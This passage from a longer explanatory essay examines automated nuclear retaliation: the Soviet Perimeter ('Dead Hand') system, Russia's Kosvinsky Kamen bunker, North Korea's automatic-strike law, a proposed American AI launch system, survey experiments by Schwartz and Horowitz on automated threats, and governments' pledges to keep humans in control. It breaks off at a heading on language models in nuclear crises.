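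China is building a launch-on-warning capability. For decades it planned to ride out an attack and retaliate with a small number of hidden missiles. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes a growing capability for what it calls an early warning counterstrike. According to the report, China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, and its satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command centre within three to four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training site, which the Pentagon interprets as practice for such a counterstrike.

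China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It would break that promise if it launched on a false warning, and officers would have only minutes to check. By 1980, American officers had sorted through thousands of harmless signals, and they still needed half an hour to end the alarm of 3 June. China's warning satellites are much newer, and its government has not said how often they produce false alarms.

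## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without the leadership

A government that is sure it could retaliate even after losing its leaders has less reason to launch on warning. In the late 1960s a Soviet commission recommended riding out an attack and striking back with whatever survived. That could work only if a launch order still reached the missiles after American warheads had destroyed Moscow, so in the 1970s Soviet engineers began developing a backup system called Perimeter. It went into service in January 1985, according to the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky's article *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026). Western writers called it the Dead Hand, and many described it as a machine that would fire the Soviet arsenal with nobody left to give the order.

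### From the preliminary command to the launch

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful public account of the procedure. In peacetime the Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the leaders sent the preliminary command. After a warning, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from their briefcase terminals. They could do this before they were sure the attack was real, because the command did not itself launch any missiles.

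The preliminary command opened the channels for a later launch order. It also allowed at least one reserve command post to give that order if the leaders were dead or out of reach. In that case, the sequence would have been as follows:

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary command | The leaders suspect an attack and enable a later launch | Political and military leaders |
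| 2. Loss of contact | The reserve post can reach neither the leaders nor the General Staff's central command post | Officers and communications equipment |
| 3. Confirmation | Sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Sensors |
| 4. Launch order | The reserve post orders retaliation | Duty officers, in most accounts |
| 5. Relay | Command missiles take off and broadcast the order by radio | Command missiles |
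| 6. Launch | Surviving missiles leave their silos | The silos' own equipment, without their crews |

If the leaders survived, the decision stayed with them. They could order a launch after the first explosions or do nothing. Podvig thinks they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the last steps on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications missile at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The missile took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the exercise looked like an ordinary test.

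Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the communication system in step 5, which carries an order when cables and ordinary radio links have failed. "Dead Hand" is a better name for the wider arrangement, in which a reserve post may act without the leadership. Much of the confusion comes from using the two names interchangeably. The dispute is about step 4; everyone agrees that the command missiles and the silos worked without people once they had an order.

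The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have verified such a low probability, and the conditions for launch are less independent than they look. One nuclear explosion in Moscow, whatever its cause, could count as confirmation of an attack and also kill the leaders who might have judged it an accident. If the preliminary command had already gone out, only the officers in the reserve post could have stopped the launch.

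### How automatic it was

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, revealed the system in *The New York Times* in October 1993. He wrote that it would launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were killed or cut off. Later in the article, he added that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was fully automated. Readers could easily conclude that the team had no real choice.

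One of Blair's sources was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Yarynich replied in the same newspaper in February 1994 that the system had a safety catch, because people in a protected command post made the final decision.

The journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* summarises it as follows. Three duty officers in a deep spherical bunker would check whether the leaders had given permission in advance, whether contact with them had been lost, and whether seismic, light, radiation and pressure readings pointed to a nuclear attack. If all three conditions held, the officers would decide whether to fire the command missiles. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally fire. Yarynich, who called the officers a "last layer of sanity", was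 less sure, because they might see no point in firing once half the world was in ruins.

These accounts are not independent, because Blair and Hoffman both relied on Yarynich, and Podvig cites his book for several of the conditions. Podvig also interviewed Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence official, and concludes that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the duty officers had.

The best separate evidence is a 1985 Soviet memorandum in which Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for the defence industry, complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for fully automatic retaliation. Under this proposal, the leaders would have switched the system to automatic during a crisis and told the other side. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained if such a system had already been running. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders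 and that the Soviet system never operated this way.

Planners also considered a version with a timer. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the command missiles would have launched themselves if nobody sent a stop order within a set period after activation. The planners dropped this version because they feared they might be unable to stop it. Communications often fail in a crisis, and such a failure could block the stop order and so cause a launch.

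An automatic step 4 would have added little to deterrence. If the duty officers refused to fire half the time, an American president planning to kill the Soviet leadership would still face a 50% chance of full retaliation. By Schelling's arithmetic, even a 1% chance could be enough to deter such an attack. Replacing the officers with a circuit would have raised a chance of retaliation that was already far more than sufficient, and would have removed the last people able to notice a mistake.

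### An alert order that one command post obeyed

Yarynich also recounted that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatically generated order to about thirty command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. One, a division's command post, followed the procedure and put its unit on alert. Officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not act on it.

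Yarynich called the order a preliminary command, and most retellings use the same term. But Podvig points out that Yarynich used it in a different sense. The order only raised the forces' level of alert, as the General Staff might do at the start of a crisis. It did not enable a launch, so no missile could have left its silo even if all thirty command posts had obeyed.

The incident shows that officers with a rigid procedure could still use their judgement. However, it was peacetime, with no sign of war, and their telephones worked. Officers in a reserve post would have to decide after losing contact with everyone above them, while their instruments showed nuclear explosions. They would have much better reason to believe their instruments.

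Military planners could also draw the opposite lesson, because nearly all the command posts would have failed to carry out the order if it had been genuine. Beudot, citing Hoffman's book, reports that officers in exercises often called headquarters to confirm a launch order. Perimeter bypasses these officers by sending its order straight to the silos. The Soviet design kept human judgement in one bunker but removed it from the many command posts where it had caught the error of the 1970s.

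### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded, published an investigation of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Russian military calls the bunker Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) is the Danish part of the investigation. The journalists went through more than two million Russian procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. The Insider reports that the plans mention at least 24 underground chambers and that the main exit is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exit.

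The documents are strong evidence of a huge building project, but they don't show that Russia had switched anything back on. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig replied that nobody had ever switched the system off. A poster the Dossier Center found gives the history of the military unit at the site. In the late 1970s, engineers proposed a command post that could survive a direct nuclear strike and began looking for a site. In 1981, surveyors found that the rock of the chosen mountain let radio signals through unusually well. Construction began in 1982 and has continued since. Object 1335 is only one of several reserve command posts, some of which are aircraft.

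Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia's leaders could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode a person makes the final decision, while in the automatic mode the system can launch without another human decision once the leaders have activated it. Another officer, Colonel Andreyev, wrote that the upgraded facility went on combat duty in 2023.

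Khodorkovsky thinks the difference between the two modes is enormous, because a person can hesitate and check again. Podvig thinks it is small, and says the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s. He argues that if the officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, it hardly matters whether the officer turns it or the light's signal goes directly to the lock.

Podvig's claim about the 1980s is hard to reconcile with the Belyakov memorandum, which treats automatic retaliation as something officials had yet to create. Podvig himself wrote in 2006 that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". He may mean that the equipment could in principle have worked automatically, though the leaders never used it that way. Khalin was describing what the technology can do, and he had reason to be proud of it, but he did not say that Putin or the General Staff intends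 to use the automatic mode.

Podvig is right that an officer who only follows a checklist offers no more protection than an automatic connection. But some officers in the 1970s did not follow theirs, so a human in the bunker offers at least some protection. In the automatic mode, protection would depend entirely on the sensors and on whoever programmed the conditions.

He worries more about automation at the start of the sequence, where people assess the warning and decide whether to send the preliminary command. Computers already do much of this work in Russia and the United States. He describes an incident from January 1978 that shows the danger. The commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the site's main computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. The computer simulated a missile attack from China, and the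 alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The army-level command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

Nobody started the launch procedure. But if a program had been authorized to send the preliminary command after such an alarm, a demonstration for a guest could have removed the main peacetime safeguard. This alone would not have caused a launch, because the reserve post would still have needed to detect explosions. The danger is that leaders and officers would have been responding to an alarm they believed was real while the system was ready to fire.

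### Whether it calmed Soviet leaders

Supporters of Perimeter claim that it made war by false alarm less likely. If the radars showed something ambiguous, the leaders could activate the system and wait to find out whether the attack was real, because the reserve post would retaliate if they were killed.

Thompson (2009) brought this explanation to a wide public in a *Wired* article based partly on interviews with Yarynich. In a blog post about the article, *Or, How I Learned To Stop Worrying*, Braverman (2009) concluded that the Soviets had built the system to deter themselves.

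A simple calculation shows that the logic is sound. Let p be the leaders' estimate of the probability that a warning is real, and s the chance that they could still retaliate if they waited. Suppose they think launching by mistake would be exactly as bad as failing to retaliate after a real attack. They will then launch at once only if p(1 − s) is greater than 1 − p, that is, if p is greater than 1/(2 − s).

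| Chance of retaliating after waiting (s) | How sure leaders must be before they launch at once |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 99% |

Leaders who trust their backup system should therefore demand much better evidence before launching early, and even stronger evidence if they think a mistaken war would be worse than a failure to retaliate. The argument depends on what they believe, so it would apply equally if Perimeter were unreliable and they did not know it.

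The evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more willing to wait during an alarm is poor. The claim comes mainly from people who built the system and had reason to present it favorably. Beudot argues that the system also relieved old and frightened men of responsibility. That motive is plausible, since Leonid Brezhnev dreaded having to decide on a nuclear strike, and Konstantin Chernenko, the leader when Perimeter entered service, was seriously ill and often in hospital. But there is no known record of a Soviet leader who chose to wait during an alarm because he trusted Perimeter.

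The timing also counts against a large effect. Beudot writes that the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning until Perimeter replaced it. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union had adopted a policy of riding out an attack more than a decade earlier, so Perimeter supported a restraint that already existed. The military handled Petrov's false alarm in 1983 without a launch, before Perimeter was in service. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter was nearing completion, the Soviet Union was preparing to retaliate faster.

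The Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 provides no evidence for this either. Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig doubts it and cites evidence that aides demonstrated the terminal to him the next day. No account of the incident describes anyone sending the preliminary command. Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders calmer in general, but no one has identified an alarm in which it made a difference.

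Activating the system and waiting also carries a risk that its supporters tend to leave out. The preliminary command is easy to send because it launches nothing, but once it has gone out, the forces can fire, and a reserve post may have authority to order them to. Leaders who activate the system to relieve the pressure on themselves shift some of the risk to a few officers in a bunker.

### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

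In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it. Strangelove, the American president's scientific adviser, shouts that the whole point is lost if you keep it a secret. Perimeter's secrecy posed the same problem. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew of the system. Even Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when it was created, told Thompson he had never heard of it, according to a passage quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

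Secrecy weakened the threat, as it had with Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders. Perimeter could deter an attack on the Soviet leadership only if American planners suspected that something like it existed.

American leaders did not need to know the details of Perimeter to be cautious. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviets would also have had submarines and some surviving silos, so an American president would have had to be extraordinarily confident that killing the leadership would prevent all of these forces from firing. Ordinary uncertainty about this probably accounted for most of the deterrence.

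Secrecy had advantages too. An enemy who knew where the reserve posts and command missiles were could have aimed at them or tried to jam their signals. A public announcement might also have failed to convince anyone. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, Americans were sceptical, though Podvig thinks the promise reflected real Soviet plans. To prove that Perimeter worked, Moscow would have had to reveal details that an enemy could use to attack it.

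Belyakov evidently saw the problem, since his proposal included notifying the adversary. In a crisis, such a warning might have deterred a strike on Moscow, but it could also have made the crisis worse, because the Americans would have learned that the Soviet Union had just put its missiles under automatic control and that a single nuclear explosion might trigger a launch.

### Medvedev, Trump and the public Dead Hand

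The system's existence has been public knowledge since 1993. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in an interview that Perimeter was on duty. Politicians and newspapers have since used it as a threat, with little regard for how it works.

The best-known case is an online quarrel between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev in the summer of 2025. Trump had shortened a deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine, and had told Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chair of the country's Security Council, to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev told Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions".

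Trump did not say whether he meant submarines with nuclear missiles or only nuclear-powered ones. The United States always has missile submarines at sea within range of Russia, so the order may have changed very little. A Kremlin spokesman made the same point a few days later and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric. Trump met Putin in Alaska on 15 August.

Medvedev's remark was hardly a threat in Schelling's sense. He named no forbidden act and no condition for retaliation, and he has little authority over Russian nuclear weapons. If he wanted to make Trump more cautious, he failed, because Trump answered with a military gesture. The episode is weak evidence about how governments would react to a serious announcement that an automatic system was on, but it shows that even a vague reference to such a system can provoke a military gesture.

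*Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, has described the system as more automatic than the evidence supports. In *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Strike System*, Yesina (2026) writes that AI software decides whether to launch the command missiles. She also describes a timer mode much like the one that planners reportedly abandoned. In her view, the system does its job, since nobody even thinks of a nuclear attack on Russia. But the absence of an attack is not evidence of deterrence, because it has many other explanations. Still, if foreigners believe stories about an automated system, a government can benefit from them without the risk of actually automating a launch.

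### North Korea's law

North Korea has publicly committed itself to automatic nuclear retaliation. A law passed by its parliament on 8 September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the command and control system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided beforehand. South Korea had openly discussed striking the North's leadership in a war, and the clause is a warning that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

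The North Korean condition is much looser than the Soviet one. Perimeter required the leaders' preliminary command, a loss of contact and confirmed nuclear explosions. The North Korean law requires only that an attack endanger the command system. A conventional missile that hits a headquarters or a communications centre might be enough, even if Kim is alive and the attacker was aiming at something else. The law also allows nuclear use when an attack on the leadership seems imminent.

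"Automatically" in the clause probably means that officers have advance instructions, as American commanders did under Eisenhower, rather than that a machine would order the launch. North Korea has no known network of sensors that could confirm nuclear explosions and order a launch by itself. In state media reports on a 2024 exercise of its "nuclear trigger" command system, units reacted to an alert and followed orders. Nobody outside the country knows who the officers are, or whether they can launch without a code from Kim.

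In September 2023 North Korea's parliament amended the constitution to commit the country to developing its nuclear weapons further. That makes it harder to bargain the weapons away, but it doesn't make the automatic clause more believable, because a dictator can change the law whenever he likes. If the threat is believable, it is because officers who have just lost their leader may expect to die anyway, and because South Korea can't rule out that they would obey.

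### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, choose among responses decided in advance, and direct the nuclear forces. They also considered other remedies, such as forces better able to survive a first strike, but doubted they would be enough.

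Despite its title, the proposal differs from the Soviet design on the most important point, what triggers a response. Perimeter was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, so that a false warning alone could not set it off. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a machine to respond faster than people can, which means acting on the warning itself. That would automate the step Podvig considers the most dangerous. During the false alarm of November 1979, such a machine would have had to recognise the error by itself within minutes.

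Designers would also have to train such a system to recognise a nuclear attack without any record of a real one. They could use simulations, but these contain only the attacks and errors that the designers have thought of, and the faults of 1979 and 1980 surprised the people who ran the warning system. An enemy might also try to deceive the system, to hide a real attack or to make an innocent event look like one.

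Luke O'Brien answered Lowther and McGiffin in War on the Rocks the following month, in an article whose title called the American Dead Hand "a dead issue". The most significant reply came from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His job was to spread AI through the armed forces, and he said nobody supported doing so more strongly, but he rejected its use in nuclear command and control.

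Lowther and McGiffin were right to worry about the shortage of time, but submarines at sea can wait to retaliate. To reduce the risk that nobody would be left to give them an order, the United States can protect more successors and build more durable communications. It could also give commanders advance permission, which Blair described in 1993 as the American version of the doomsday machine. These options all have drawbacks, but none requires a computer to decide within minutes whether a war has begun.

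American policy has since moved away from the proposal. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. The American commitment is more useful because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Neither statement sets a minimum time for a person to examine a warning, so an officer with thirty seconds to approve a computer's assessment would satisfy the wording of both.

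## Experiments on whether people yield to automated threats

No government is publicly known to have switched on an automatic nuclear launch system in a crisis and told its opponent, so there is no historical evidence on whether the opponent would give way. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tried to find out by presenting an imaginary crisis to members of the British public and to MPs.

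### An invasion of Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Participants first read that Putin has warned NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. This warning does not mention nuclear weapons.

They then read a scenario in which Putin explicitly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Some participants read that the decision to launch stays with him, while others read his announcement that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated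 version, that the system is on.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, which measures the threat's credibility. To measure its effectiveness, they asked whether Britain should join other NATO forces in crossing the line. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled:

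| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

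In the 2023 survey, 35% of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, which did not mention nuclear weapons, and 56% thought so after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, according to the version of the study that Schwartz and Horowitz circulated in 2025. Support for crossing the line was 54% after the vague warning and 45% after an explicit threat.

Participants were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line when a computer controlled the weapons (20%) than when Putin did (10.9%). Even so, more than 40% supported crossing it under either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that the change in credibility accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on opposition.

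The 2023 text stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this line in 2024 because a real system might well have an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but they were no longer significantly less willing to defy it.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to have drawbacks for the threatener, by making the British feel more threatened, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up their own nuclear weapons. In 2023 they found no significant difference on these measures between the automated threat and the one Putin controlled. Explicit threats of both kinds had these effects when compared with the vague warning, so the responses may already have been too strong for automation to increase them much.

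The finding about accidents is a problem for the theory, because a target gains from yielding only if yielding makes nuclear use less likely. In 2023 automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after defiance by about 12 points, and of mistaken use without defiance by about 13. Automation therefore hardly changed how much safer NATO could expect to be if it held back.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down. That would work if backing down ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off, just as Schelling's roulette wheel stops once the other side meets the demands. If the system stays on, a target that fears accidents has little to gain by yielding.

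### Why MPs gave way to a threat they found no more credible

The MPs are the group closest to real decisions, though few of them are experts on nuclear weapons. The polling company YouGov recruited them, and their party membership was close to that of the whole House of Commons. Because there were so few, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order. They thought nuclear use was about equally likely in both cases, but they were about nine percentage points less willing to defy the computerized threat than the other one, a net change of ten or eleven MPs.

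Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, one of which is uncertainty. MPs may have had the same best guess for both threats but less confidence in it when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a machine. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person unsure whether God exists should believe anyway, since believing requires little sacrifice and wrongly disbelieving could mean eternal damnation. Similarly, backing down over Estonia would do limited harm, while a nuclear war might do unlimited harm.

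This explanation also assumes that the MPs disliked the uncertainty itself. Many people do, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. The assumption is needed because only the average probability matters in Schelling's arithmetic. Someone who is sure that the chance of nuclear use is 39% should make the same choice as someone who thinks it could equally well be anything from 10% to 68%. The comparison with Pascal is less helpful, because a 38.5% chance of nuclear war should already frighten anyone who reasons like Pascal, whoever controls the weapons.

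The other possible explanation is that MPs thought an unprecedented automatic system would make it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. This fits the 2024 survey, in which members of the public, who have no voters to answer to, were not significantly more willing to yield. If this explanation is right, an automated threat works by giving politicians an excuse, and it could work even on those who do not find it more credible than a non-automated one. Researchers could test this by telling some MPs that the public will never learn about the automation.

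The result may also be partly chance. The 2025 version used one-sided tests, which check only for a difference in the expected direction. On the full seven-point scale of support and opposition, automation moved MPs by 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The nine-point difference appears when the seven answers are collapsed into two groups, and it is statistically stronger, with a p-value of about 0.02 in the published article. Because the finding depends so much on how the answers are grouped, it needs repeating with more MPs. Making the nuclear threat explicit in the first place moved MPs by 0.39 points, about twice as much as automating it.

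Also unlike the public, MPs did not think an automated system would be much more prone to accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs trusted governments to test such a system properly before using it. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 give little support for that trust. Neither does a 2021 survey that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, in which most of the 85 experts thought that technologies such as AI make unintended nuclear escalation more likely.

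### The problem the scenario removes

Participants in all three surveys knew the system was on because intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would have to decide whether to believe its rival's claim that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that this would be very hard. Leaders dislike giving up control, so the claim sounds unlikely. A country would not hand over its source code as proof, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation helps coerce others, a government has a reason to pretend it has automated.

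They answer that a threatener does not need to convince anyone completely. A leader could stage a test, make a public announcement that would be embarrassing to retract, or rely on the other side's spies to discover the truth. The claim would also be more believable from a government that is losing a war or is known to distrust its own officers.

Partial belief would still weaken the effect. Suppose people who are certain the system is on raise their estimate of nuclear use by 12.3 points, and those who think it is off treat the threat as an ordinary one. People who give the claim a 30% chance of being true should then raise their estimate by less than four points. They might even lower it if they took a suspected bluff about automation as a sign that Putin was bluffing about nuclear weapons too.

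The choices were also hypothetical. No respondent was in danger, had to answer to an ally, or could send Putin a reply. Real fear might make people more willing to yield, but responsibility for defending Estonia might make them less willing. Sceptics about nuclear coercion point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept their presence, but India fought to remove the troops.

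Schwartz and Horowitz leave readers to decide whether their scenario made it easy or hard for a threat to work. A Russian threat might have been less likely to work because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, and because Russia had already made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But Russia had also accepted enormous losses in Ukraine and already had Perimeter, which might have made a threat more believable.

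The target in the surveys can only cross the line or hold back. A real government could respond with its own commitment, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an explicit promise not to back down might make the threat less effective. It would also leave both sides committed to incompatible positions.

### Wargames

Wargames let participants respond to each other, though with fewer controls than a survey. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame about autonomous weapons in a conventional conflict. Players changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve, which is close to what Schelling would have predicted. But the speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

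RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. In the Estonian scenario, for example, Russian sensors might misidentify a routine NATO air patrol as the start of an attack. A target that decides to yield to an automated threat would therefore have to do so in a way the machine can detect.

RAND called its study exploratory. One game is weak evidence about how often machines would escalate by mistake, because the designers had to decide how the imaginary machines behaved. The players' use of autonomy to signal resolve is more informative, because they came up with it themselves.

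The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has run a nuclear wargame in which players fear losing control of their own forces. Some gave launch authority to officers at missile sites, much as Eisenhower had given it to his commanders. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider was more disturbed by how often players wanted to fully automate the launch and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. Her game is short and stressful, and players usually did not explain how the automation would work. A real government would have engineers and officers to raise objections, but people who think they are about to lose the ability to respond seem easily tempted to automate.

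An automated system would also attract hackers. Schneider and two colleagues reported in 2023 that many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system did so. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack.

### More reason to bluff than to build

Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects they found as "meaningful but modest", but conclude that governments may be tempted to automate. Judging by the numbers in the earlier model of false triggers, that temptation should be weak. In that model, the disputed territory is worth 10 to the threatener, and a nuclear war is a loss of 1,000. If automation makes the target nine percentage points more likely to yield, a generous reading of the MP survey, the threatener gains 0.9 on average. An added risk of accidental war above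 0.09%, or about one in 1,100, would outweigh that gain.

Defiance is a greater danger than accidents. If NATO defies a threat that Putin controls, he can still decide to do nothing, but if it defies an automatic threat with no override, the weapon goes off. Even a 1% chance of defiance would give the threatener an expected loss of 10, more than ten times what it gains. More than 40% of the public supported crossing the line in 2023, so a government could hardly count on the risk being that low.

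A government that reasons this way would do better to claim that it had automated its weapons than to automate them, though opponents who reason the same way will doubt the claim. Leaders who no longer care much about the consequences of a nuclear war are the exception. Schwartz and Horowitz have in mind a leader who is losing on the battlefield and takes a desperate gamble to recover.

They also expect automation to appeal to countries that fear losing their leaders or conventional forces very quickly. This fear motivated Perimeter and the proposal for an American Dead Hand, and it concerns surviving an attack more than coercion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, likewise treats the ability to retaliate after a first strike as the main influence on whether AI makes nuclear relations more or less stable. Countries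 with submarines or other forces that can survive an attack have less reason to take the risk of automating.

### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have said that humans will stay in control, but their promises cover different things and none is a treaty:

| Promise | What humans are to control | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US *Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Guides American forces until a president changes the policy |
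| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing in law, and neither side can inspect the other |
| French and British policy | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the government's decision | Nothing beyond each government's own policy |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | States a policy, without a penalty or a ban on funds |
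| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Nothing in law |

The US–China statement rules out the system in the Estonian scenario, but not computers that only advise the people who decide. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and that this bias contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. Because the program could not launch anything, a promise about the launch decision alone would not have covered it, though the French and British wording would have.

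In April 2023, US Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill to bar federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. Instead, in the defence authorisation act that Joe Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This statement of policy makes an automated system harder to defend politically, but it does not bar funding for one.

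The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) used the strongest language. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that prevent such systems from independently starting a decision to use nuclear weapons. Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed six nuclear-armed countries among the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China must have abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or voted no. A vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a country plans to automate, because the text mentions the French and British promises. Russia, however, has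 made no comparable pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

The American government also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that called for a three-day meeting of member states in 2026. It had supported a similar resolution in 2024. According to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it objected that the new text could lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology.

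The General Assembly put nuclear command systems on the provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, but a second resolution would be no more binding than the first. In October the UN announced a new initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement that did not settle whether future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

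Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding treaty against automated launch that each member would also write into its own law. They admit that verifying compliance might be impossible. This problem matters less for coercion than for retaliation, because an automated threat can coerce only if the other side knows about it. A country that used one to hold on to Estonia would have to announce, truthfully or not, that it was breaking the treaty. A secret system meant only for retaliation, like Perimeter, could escape notice for years.

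## Language models playing nuclear crises

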